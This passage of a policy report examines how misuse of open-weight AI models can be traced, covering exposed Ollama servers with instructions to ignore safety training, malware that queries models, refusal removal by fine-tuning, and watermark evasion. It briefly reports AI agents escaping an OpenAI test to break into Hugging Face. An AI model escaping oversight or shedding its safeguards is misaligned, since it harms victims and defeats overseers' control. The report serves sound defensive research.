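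Xu and colleagues also measured how often outsiders could work out which terms applied to a model at all. The share was 38% after one step, rose above half at some of the next few steps, and fell to 9% at the seventh. They describe a "governance horizon" at seven steps, where the share falls below 20%. That makes the problem sound more distant than it is, because outsiders usually could not identify the terms even after one step.

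A missing licence is poor evidence of bad intent, since someone who compresses a model for a friend's laptop may leave the field blank. The original model's terms may still legally bind that person. Even a clear licence doesn't stop a determined user. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

### Servers left open to the internet

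Ollama is free software that runs open-weight models on a person's own machine. By default only that machine can reach the model, but some owners open it to the whole internet, by mistake or for convenience. Outsiders can then find it by scanning. *Silent Brothers*, by the security researchers at SentinelLABS, describes a scan they ran with Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet. In January, The Hacker News (2026) reported that a little over 30% of the servers found were in China.

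Over 293 days, the scan found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries. About 36% appeared only once, while roughly 23,000 servers produced 76% of all observations. If the scan identified servers by network address, it may have counted some home computers more than once, because internet providers often change their customers' addresses.

At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. SentinelLABS could see only the instructions that servers returned when queried. The low figure is weak evidence that misuse is rare, because a model installed without safeguards needs no such instructions, and a criminal who keeps Ollama's default setting never appears in the scan.

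The owner of an exposed server may also be a victim. Anyone who finds the server can use it to write spam at the owner's expense, and nearly half of the servers could also run code or operate other software. If police traced the spam to the server, they might identify a student who had changed one setting instead of the spammer. SentinelLABS warns of this kind of hijacking, but its scan counted vulnerable servers and did not measure how many had been hijacked.

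Even finding the owner is difficult. Depending on the method, 16–19% of the servers could not be matched to a type of network, such as a cloud company or a home internet provider. A cloud company can switch off a customer's server, but nobody has the same power over a home computer.

### Malware that carries its own prompts

Some malware queries a language model while it runs. Such malware usually has to contain its prompts, the model's address and a key for using it, and anyone who obtains a sample can read them. This gives investigators a partial substitute for usage records.

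Google Threat Intelligence Group recovered the built-in prompt from PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that uses a small Gemini model. The program sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini replies with the places to tap or swipe. The prompt contains a harmless role for Gemini and an instruction to calculate positions on the screen. The analysts did not have every instruction, because the attackers supply the goal separately. Google could disable the assets connected with the program, although the attackers had designed it to let them replace its Gemini keys remotely.

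In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described LAMEHUG, malware that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. The malware used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for collecting files and information about the infected computer. It reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so Hugging Face could see its requests and cancel the keys it used. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. It based this attribution on the wider attack, since anyone can use Qwen and its use therefore does little to identify the attacker.

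A month later, the security company ESET found ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, and named it PromptLock. It looked like the first AI-powered ransomware, but researchers at New York University then explained that they had written it as an experiment. The technical analysis correctly described what the program could do but couldn't show whether its makers meant to attack anyone, so not every sample should be counted as a case of misuse.

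Attackers probably get most of their help from a model while writing the malware, and the finished program then contains no prompts. Google found two malware families of this kind in Russian-linked attacks on Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of code that did nothing except make the program look innocent. One checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. In the other, comments pointed out which parts were unused, as a model might do if asked for filler. Google concluded that a model had written the decoy code but did not name the model.

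### Google's zero-day case

Google's most closely argued inference of this kind, from May 2026, concerns a zero-day, a flaw that attackers know about before the software's maker can fix it. Several criminal groups were planning to use it against many targets at once. Their Python script bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems, but only if the attacker already had a valid username and password.

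Google had high confidence that AI had helped find the flaw and turn it into a working attack. The evidence is stronger that AI helped write the attack. The script had many tutorial-style notes, detailed help menus and a tidy textbook layout. It also gave the flaw an official severity score that nobody had assigned. Language models often write such notes and invent such scores, and criminals have little reason to do either.

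The case for AI having found the flaw depends more on the kind of flaw. The tool's programmers had added an exception that contradicted their own security check. Traditional scanners look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so they tend to miss contradictions like this, while language models are fairly good at noticing them. But skilled people also find such mistakes, so a criminal could have spotted the exception unaided and then asked a model to write the script, and the script would have looked the same.

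Google did not believe the criminals had used Gemini. It can judge this well because it can search its own records, but it can't search anyone else's. Other possibilities included Claude, ChatGPT and every capable open-weight model. Another company may still have the prompts if the criminals used a hosted model, but if they ran Qwen or gpt-oss themselves, the only record is on their own computers.

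Without the prompts, Google couldn't tell whether a model had refused at first, whether the criminals had removed its safeguards, or how long they would have needed without the model. But learning about the flaw mattered far more to defenders than identifying the model. Google could still warn the software's maker, and it thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack.

Evidence from style will also become less useful. An attacker can easily delete the explanatory notes or ask the model to leave them out. As more ordinary programmers write code with AI, signs of AI in a malicious script will help less in distinguishing the attacker from other people.

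### What incident responders can recover

Incident responders are the specialists an organisation calls in after a break-in. They can examine infected computers, the tools an attacker left there and records of network traffic, which might include connections to a service that hosts a model. If they or the police get hold of the attacker's own server, they may find the model and a history of prompts.

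Forensic analysis is much better at reconstructing what an attacker did inside a network than at showing what happened beforehand. In a series of attacks on widely used AI software, for example, Google's analysis showed that criminals tried to move from the compromised software into victims' wider networks, in some cases to demand a ransom. But if an attacker used a private copy of Llama to choose a target and write the first email, the victim's computers would contain the email and no record that Llama was used.

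Even when the AI tools used in an attack are known, the model behind them may not be. Google analysed a suspected Chinese state-linked group that had used two AI hacking agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One agent used a memory system to track what it had learned about the target and decide what to try next. Google named the agents and the memory system but not the model that powered them. People can often run this kind of software with a choice of models, so the agent's name isn't enough to tell whether the model was open or closed.

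Responders also see only the victims who notice an attack and ask for help. A ministry with a security contract is much more likely to do both than a pensioner who has lost $3,000 to a scammer, so responders' cases overrepresent break-ins at large organisations and underrepresent fraud.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and model ancestry

If the script had carried a watermark, Google's analysts might have been able to identify the model that wrote it. A text watermark slightly changes how often certain words appear in a model's output. Suppose a secret rule marks half of the possible words as preferred at each point. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would be preferred, give or take 7. If a watermarked model's text contained 140, the excess would be more than five times the normal variation, and someone who knew the rule could be almost certain that the text came from that model. If another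 model then paraphrased the text and the count fell to 108, the excess would be too small to distinguish from chance.

A company that hosts a model can add a watermark as the model generates text. People who run an open-weight model control that step and can leave it out. Researchers have therefore tried to train watermarks into the weights, but Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove or bypass these too by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights.

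A fingerprint identifies a model rather than its output. A developer might secretly train the model to give an odd answer to an odd question, then put that question to a service it suspects of running a copy. Further training can make the model less likely to give that answer, and a service can filter out strange questions. The method also works only if someone can query the model, so it doesn't help with a copy on a criminal's laptop.

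Ancestry tracing compares models' weights. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay numerically close to those of the model it came from, so researchers can work out that an unlabelled model on Hugging Face descends from, say, Llama. Heavy retraining and merging weaken the resemblance, and distillation can remove it altogether because the student model has its own weights.

Tse and colleagues argue that such techniques are still worthwhile because they make anonymous misuse harder and can support a later investigation. That seems reasonable for careless users. But everyone who downloads gpt-oss gets the same file, so even a perfect watermark would identify only the model, not which of millions of possible users ran it. A usage record is much more informative because it connects a prompt to an account.

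### Inferring misuse from hosted services

Tse and colleagues also propose that developers use misuse observed by others to infer what they can't see themselves. If criminals on a comparable closed service mostly ask for help with malware and phishing, people who misuse downloaded models probably want similar help. They suggest combining this approach with monitoring publicly available modified models and a shared early-warning system.

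Z.ai could draw on more direct evidence of how people might misuse downloaded copies of GLM, because its own API records show what people try to do with the model. OpenAI's Chinese police case gives this approach some support, because the user claimed that colleagues had tried open-weight models for the same kind of work the user brought to ChatGPT.

Misuse seen on hosted services is a much better guide to the kinds of misuse of open-weight models than to the amount. Hosted services ban people and sometimes check their identity, which could push the most determined criminals towards downloaded models and make misuse more common there. But running a large model takes money and some skill, which could keep out petty scammers and make misuse less common. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a developer can't estimate misuse of an open-weight model by multiplying the rate on a hosted service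 by the number of downloads.

Usage records for hosted models have a gap where safeguards work well. Someone who expects Claude to refuse questions about pathogens may never ask, so Anthropic's records would understate the interest in a model that doesn't refuse. These are the cases a developer would most want to know about before publishing weights.

### What repositories and hosts can enforce

Tse and colleagues regard repositories and hosting companies as the main remaining place to check identities and monitor use once the developer has lost control of a model. A repository can delete a model or an account. Hugging Face also lets publishers require people to log in and accept conditions before downloading. 10a Labs found thousands of models without safeguards there through a keyword search, so Hugging Face evidently doesn't remove a model merely because someone has stripped its refusals.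 That policy is defensible because safety researchers and security testers also use such models.

Much less is known about ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese counterpart, which neither 10a Labs nor Xu and colleagues covered. China's national cybersecurity standards committee has urged developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules and specify prohibited uses, according to Tse and colleagues, but that recommendation doesn't show what ModelScope enforces.

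Xu and colleagues simulated two kinds of rule that a repository might adopt to keep restrictions visible. The first let models with missing licences inherit their parents' terms. It had no effect when the repository applied it to fewer than half of those models, partly because many had no ancestor with clear terms. The second worked better. It required every publisher to declare a licence, with restrictive terms as the default, and at 75% enforcement it extended the horizon from seven steps to about 20 on average. This would help honest users know the rules, but a fraudster could declare the licence correctly and still misuse the model.

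A company that runs open-weight models for customers has stronger powers than a repository, similar to those of a closed developer, but it may not want to use them. For example, 10a Labs describes Venice.ai, which sells access to mainstream models and to deliberately uncensored ones, including a version of Z.ai's GLM 4.7 Flash with its refusals removed. Venice also commissioned a modified Mistral model, which other people then republished 73 times.

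Hosts that do monitor may not tell the developer what they find. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected complaints about this for NIST, the US standards agency, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Workshop participants said that many organisations don't check whether people are breaking their terms of service, even where customised models could produce child sexual abuse material.

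Rao and colleagues found that companies have few incentives to report incidents, and that their privacy promises to business customers can prevent them from sharing records. Public incident databases each use their own criteria, and participants complained that monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. These findings are practitioners' opinions rather than measurements, and they predate LAMEHUG and the studies by 10a Labs and SentinelLABS. They help explain why a host could hold the prompts from an attack while the model's developer knew nothing about it.

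Better sharing would link more attacks to particular models, but it wouldn't cover copies that people run privately. The public evidence shows that people misuse open-weight models, at least to make abusive images and steal files, but it rarely identifies them. 10a Labs didn't try to find out who was behind the accounts it studied, and CERT-UA's attribution of LAMEHUG is unusual. No one can calculate a rate of misuse from the counts of models, servers and malware samples, because a stripped model might have one curious owner or ten thousand users, some of them criminals.

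## Pre-release experiments on open-weight models

A developer that can't count the misuse of an open-weight model after release has to estimate it beforehand. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests, which some developers have relied on, is a poor guide because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On a set of long-answer questions about making biological weapons, the ordinary version scored zero because it refused to answer, while a copy that OpenAI had trained to cooperate scored higher than OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

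Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't stop people from retraining the model and sharing the result. The developer therefore needs to test, before release, what the model could do if an adversary retrained it.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues simulated an adversary who had technical expertise, good software for training models, the ability to collect specialised data and at least $1 million for computing, but who could not have built a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This profile covers four of Zhang's six attributes, leaving out the number of people involved and the time they have.

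A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Novices don't usually have the $1 million for computing that the study assumes, but the threshold and the budget are consistent if a capable group modifies the model and novices then use it. No novices took part in the study, which measured the model's answers to questions, not what a person could do with them in a laboratory.

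The researchers covered biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, OpenAI's other category of severe risk, because they thought gpt-oss was far from the threshold and that extra training would not bring it much closer. They trained one copy to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained copies further on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises.

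For comparison, they used OpenAI's closed model o3, in a version that did not refuse, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The results for the copy trained on biology were:

| Biology test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
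| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing experiments from unpublished instructions | Worse | Better than all three |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the modified gpt-oss matched o3 and scored about 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, a task that is probably closer to making a weapon than answering written questions is.

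The hacking results were weaker. The researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Training on 264 challenges barely changed the model's score on professional-level ones, which stayed below o3's. In the ranges, every model failed completely unless the researchers gave it hints.

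Removing refusals couldn't improve gpt-oss's results on the hacking tasks, because the model had never refused them. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. A later model could therefore get much better at hacking just by improving at long tasks.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a bank's live network probably could not.

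OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to High capability and whether its release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On the first question, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not brought the model to High capability. On the second, OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most tests. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

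The comparison behind the second answer was uneven because the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss. DeepSeek's model might have improved with the same treatment, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, erring on the side of caution. But it may underestimate gpt-oss's overall capabilities. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their tools were basic, and their hacking exercises included no real zero-days.

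The choice of o3 also makes the result sound slightly more reassuring than it was, because OpenAI had released a more capable closed product, ChatGPT Agent, a month earlier and was already treating it as High in biology. Zhang cites the gpt-oss tests as evidence of how small the gap between open and closed models had become. On tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss was 1.2 percentage points behind a leading closed OpenAI model, and the best open and closed models were within five points of estimated expert performance.

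### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Newer models have made OpenAI's hacking results a poor guide to open-weight models in general. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far the best open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pairs each open-weight model with closed models that performed about as well, then counts the months between their releases.

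Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on 70 short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. It therefore lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In one simulation, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

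Open-weight models were also cheaper. One long run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. With $1,000, an attacker could afford 11 runs with Opus or about 840 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was noticeably worse at the long attack.

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, so a model that succeeded there might still fail against a well-protected company. On the other hand, a determined attacker would fine-tune the models or otherwise try hard to improve their results, which AISI did not do.

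AISI's figures cover only cyber tasks. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models in biology too, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that SaferAI set, so an adversary would not have needed to remove safeguards to use it for such tasks.

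The gap in ability between open and closed models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved turning software flaws into attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

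Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models after its release in August. Closed models have also kept advancing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, defenders have about that long to prepare for a downloadable model with similar skills.

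### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals gives users access to any dangerous knowledge it contains. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep that knowledge out by filtering documents on subjects such as hazardous pathogens from the model's initial training data.

The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, which filtered documents out of the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that this substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk and used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtering also removed many harmless documents, which could matter to a biology student who later uses the model.

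In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025), one of O'Brien's co-authors, estimated that curating the training data makes a model about ten times as resistant to tampering. But enough fine-tuning on enough data can defeat any known safeguard. Filtering could stop a hobbyist who has only a weekend to work on the model, but the adversary in OpenAI's study could probably pay to restore the missing knowledge.

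In OpenAI's own attempt, by contrast, filtering does not seem to have weakened the model's biology ability. OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. Once both models had stopped refusing, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than expected from its general ability.

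*Open Technical Problems* treats this as a case of ineffective filtering. That is a little harsh, because the comparison mainly tested the effect of halving the relevant material. If 1,000 documents explain a laboratory method, a model can still learn plenty from 500 of them. Removing nearly all of them is a different intervention, and developers rarely disclose enough about their filters for outsiders to compare the two.

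Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, the US company behind the open-weight model Inkling, suggests that much dangerous biology consists of specific findings that a model is unlikely to work out for itself. Hacking is harder to filter out because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and because it depends so much on general skill at long tasks. Even in biology, a model with a web browser could look up some of what its developer removed. Browsing was one of the main reasons gpt-oss improved in OpenAI's experiment.

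Later work questions whether resistance to fine-tuning is the right goal. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations, which takes far fewer resources than retraining it.

### The marginal risk argument and its critics

Companies that publish weights usually accept that some people will misuse them, but argue that one more release changes little. Thinking Machines says that Inkling does not extend what open-weight models can do in dangerous fields, that models at least as strong are already available to download, and that defenders already have to cope with them. If this is right, withholding Inkling would deprive honest users of a model they could adapt and inspect, while criminals would download another.

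Supporters add that open-weight models help defenders. In July 2026, Nvidia and other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open cybersecurity tools, and it now has more than 100 members. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that any advanced AI can be misused and that keeping weights closed won't stop determined attackers. It says defenders should have models they can inspect, adapt and run without sending sensitive data to anyone.

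The alliance's main example is a break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that had escaped from one of OpenAI's tests. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed AI tools, but they blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish them from an attacker's. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

This is good evidence that investigators need a model that won't refuse them, but weaker evidence that everyone else needs the same model, because closed developers can approve investigators in advance, as Anthropic does. But approval takes time, and a company that has just been hacked may not want to send its records to another company, especially the one whose agents broke in.

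Both sides of this dispute have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* reports the absence of three companies that earn much of their AI revenue from closed models.

One reply to the marginal risk argument is that developers rarely measure marginal risk. Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations don't compare a model with a baseline. Even careful comparisons are incomplete. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, and Thinking Machines says Inkling's results are in line with those of other open-weight models but gives no scores in its explanation. Neither company measured how much more a person could do with the new model than with an older one.

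Small increases in risk can also accumulate. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 30% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and each new release scores four points more than the last. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet after ten releases the score is 70%. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about their own method and recommended that developers consider absolute risk as well. Comparing each release to a fixed baseline would reveal the increase even if no single company had caused much of it. Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 as the baseline for one of its thresholds.

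The supporters still have a good point about individual decisions, since a company that withholds the tenth model can't undo the release of the previous nine. But their argument is a better defence of one company's release than of a policy that lets every company reason the same way.

### Monitoring a model before its weights go out

Staged release gives a developer some evidence that pre-release tests can't, because the developer can watch how people use the hosted model before deciding whether to release the weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends withholding weights until a hosted release has run long enough without substantial harm.

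Thinking Machines proposes giving defenders early access so that they can fix their systems, then letting vetted defenders fine-tune the model and vetted researchers study its internals. The public would get monitored access before the company published the weights, if it published them at all. Thinking Machines has a commercial reason to favor the middle stages, because it sells a hosted fine-tuning service.

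Thinking Machines did not follow the full sequence for Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the full model's weights were available at launch in July, while the smaller version's weights would follow after testing. The company had tested Inkling internally, given four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests. It found no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models gave. Willison's *Inkling* (2026) found the model's documentation much shorter than is usual for US developers. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or make it stop.

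Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a better test of staged release because Z.ai delayed the weights specifically over the model's hacking skills. The company launched the hosted model on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to spend two weeks testing and strengthening its safeguards. The company published the weights on 28 August.

Z.ai published several cybersecurity scores at launch. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding flaws in source code, slightly above Claude Mythos 5's 83.8%, but 54.4% at turning flaws into attacks, far below Mythos 5's 78.0%. These scores gave outsiders a fair idea of why the company was worried.

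Much less is public about what the two weeks added. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report on the weights release, quotes Z.ai as saying it carried out two extra weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, but gives no results. Z.ai could usefully have published how many misuse attempts it saw, what its security partners found, and whether it changed the weights as a result.

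Two weeks is also a short time to watch for rare events. If serious attempts to misuse the hosted model occurred once a month on average and Z.ai noticed every one, the chance of seeing none in 14 days would still be e^(−14/30), or about 63%. Z.ai had also announced roughly when it would release the weights, so a criminal had good reason to wait for a copy that nobody could monitor.

Defenders may have needed longer too. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai and Chinese security teams found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Only 53 were public at launch. Z.ai kept the rest confidential and notified the projects. Maintainers may have fixed some quickly, but anyone who downloaded the weights two weeks after launch could use GLM-5.3 to look for any that remained unfixed. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*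 reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

Z.ai kept a little control through its licence, which requires companies with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before offering GLM-5.3 as a service. The requirement covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams, but presumably not a small host that specialises in uncensored models.

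Kimi K3's hosted period was even shorter, but outsiders learned more from it. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July and found K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block any of this work. The public had an independent estimate of K3's hacking ability before anyone could download the model, although the four days before the planned deadline would have left Moonshot little time to respond to a worse result.

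## Outside scorecards and legally required reports

Outsiders can test a model's hacking skills, as AISI and its US counterpart did with Kimi K3, but they can't test whether a company looks for misuse or admits what it finds. For that, they mostly compare what companies publish. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 questions about how they build, release and monitor their models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on safety more generally.

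### How the scorecards treat misuse

Wan and colleagues award one point or none for each question. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Seven questions cover monitoring after release. They ask whether the company:

- pays outsiders who find flaws (a bug bounty)
- has a process for reporting flaws
- explains when it would take legal action against good-faith researchers
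- collects and summarises user feedback
- works with governments on evaluation
- discloses major security incidents
- discloses misuse of its model

Seven expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave companies letter grades in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. One of the ten indicators under "information sharing" covers incident reports and promises to notify governments. The reviewers graded each area as a whole, so no company has a separate grade for incident reporting.

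The table gives the monitoring points from Wan and colleagues and the information-sharing grades from the Future of Life Institute. A dash means the developer was not in that index.

| Developer | Model scored in 2025 | Monitoring points (of 7) | Information-sharing grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open-weight | 7 | – |
| AI21 Labs | Open-weight | 5 | – |
| Meta | Open-weight | 2 | D+ |
| Alibaba | Open-weight | 0 | D |
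| DeepSeek | Open-weight | 0 | D- |
| Writer | Closed | 6 | – |
| OpenAI | Closed | 5 | B- |
| Anthropic | Closed | 4 | B+ |
| Amazon | Closed | 4 | – |
| Google | Closed | 3 | B- |
| Mistral | Closed | 3 | D- |
| Midjourney | Closed | 0 | – |
| xAI | Closed | 0 | D |
| Z.ai | – | – | D |

The developers with open-weight models averaged about 50 points across all 100 questions, compared with 35 for the others. On monitoring they averaged slightly lower, at 2.8 out of seven compared with 3.1, but a gap that small means little among 13 companies.

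The open-weight developers differ far more from each other. IBM and AI21 Labs together earned 12 of a possible 14 monitoring points, while Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek together earned two of 21. Those three also ranked in the bottom half overall, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the same study. IBM and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. The type of customer may therefore affect disclosure more than whether the weights are public.

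The monitoring points are a poor guide to how much misuse a company reports. Mistral has as many points as Google, which publishes regular threat reports, even though the Future of Life Institute found no such reports from Mistral. OpenAI scored one point higher than Anthropic because Anthropic had not published key terms of its bug bounty.

The index also scores each company on a single flagship model, chosen in May 2025. That model was o3 for OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 for Google, so the scores don't show how well either company tracks misuse of gpt-oss or Gemma.

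The Future of Life Institute looked more directly at incident reports but missed some. As evidence for Google, its index lists one threat report, from January 2025, although Google had published three more before the cut-off. A reader who relied on the index would think Google had stopped publishing these reports.

Comparing two editions of the safety index is more informative. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded that researchers found no framework for serious incidents at Anthropic. By June 2026, Anthropic had published one. It calls for an incident commander and a team of experts, and commits the company to legal reporting deadlines. Anthropic wrote it to comply with Californian and European law, which suggests the new laws changed what the company disclosed, and perhaps what it did.

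OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Google DeepMind said it aimed to tell governments if a model reached a dangerous capability and posed a serious public risk that safeguards had not reduced. That aim concerns what a model can do, so it wouldn't necessarily cover a criminal whom Google caught using Gemini.

### What public documents leave out

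A scorecard based on public documents can't distinguish a company whose investigators pass everything they find to the police from a company with no investigators, if neither publishes anything. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this problem and says it also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Its survey could have filled some of the gaps, but xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't return it.

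Wan and colleagues sometimes give a company a point for saying that it lacks some information and naming who has it. This is fair when a developer rents computers and only the cloud company knows how much electricity those computers used. If the same rule were applied to misuse, a company would earn a point for being honest about what it can't see, which is useful to know but doesn't protect anyone.

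They also found that no company published detailed usage statistics for its flagship model. Outsiders therefore could not calculate the rate of misuse even if a developer disclosed every case.

Mistral objects that the safety index penalises open-source work. It argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that businesses using its open-weight models can add the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

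Mistral is right about some indicators. One is whether a developer stops people from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which is much harder once the weights are public. But Mistral could release open weights and still promise to notify governments of serious incidents, or publish misuse it finds on its own hosted service. Wan and colleagues scored Mistral for Medium 3, a closed model, and the company still ranked near the bottom.

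### Which misuse companies must report

The law can require a company to disclose information it would rather keep private. The rules in Europe, California, New York and China differ mainly in how much harm has to happen before a company must report.

The EU AI Act covers serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly causes a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The definition depends on the harm, so misuse by a threat actor can qualify.

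The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute, a company that signs must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. It must then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The report has to cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause.

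Wan and colleagues report that by late 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the whole code, and xAI had signed part of it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta had not signed it. They must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they can show compliance another way.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

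- A breach of a model's weights that causes death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Most misuse could qualify only under the second. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is high. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's control.

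| Rules | When misuse is reportable | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | It causes serious harm, including a single death | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2–15 days under the code |
| California's SB 53 | It causes catastrophic harm | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
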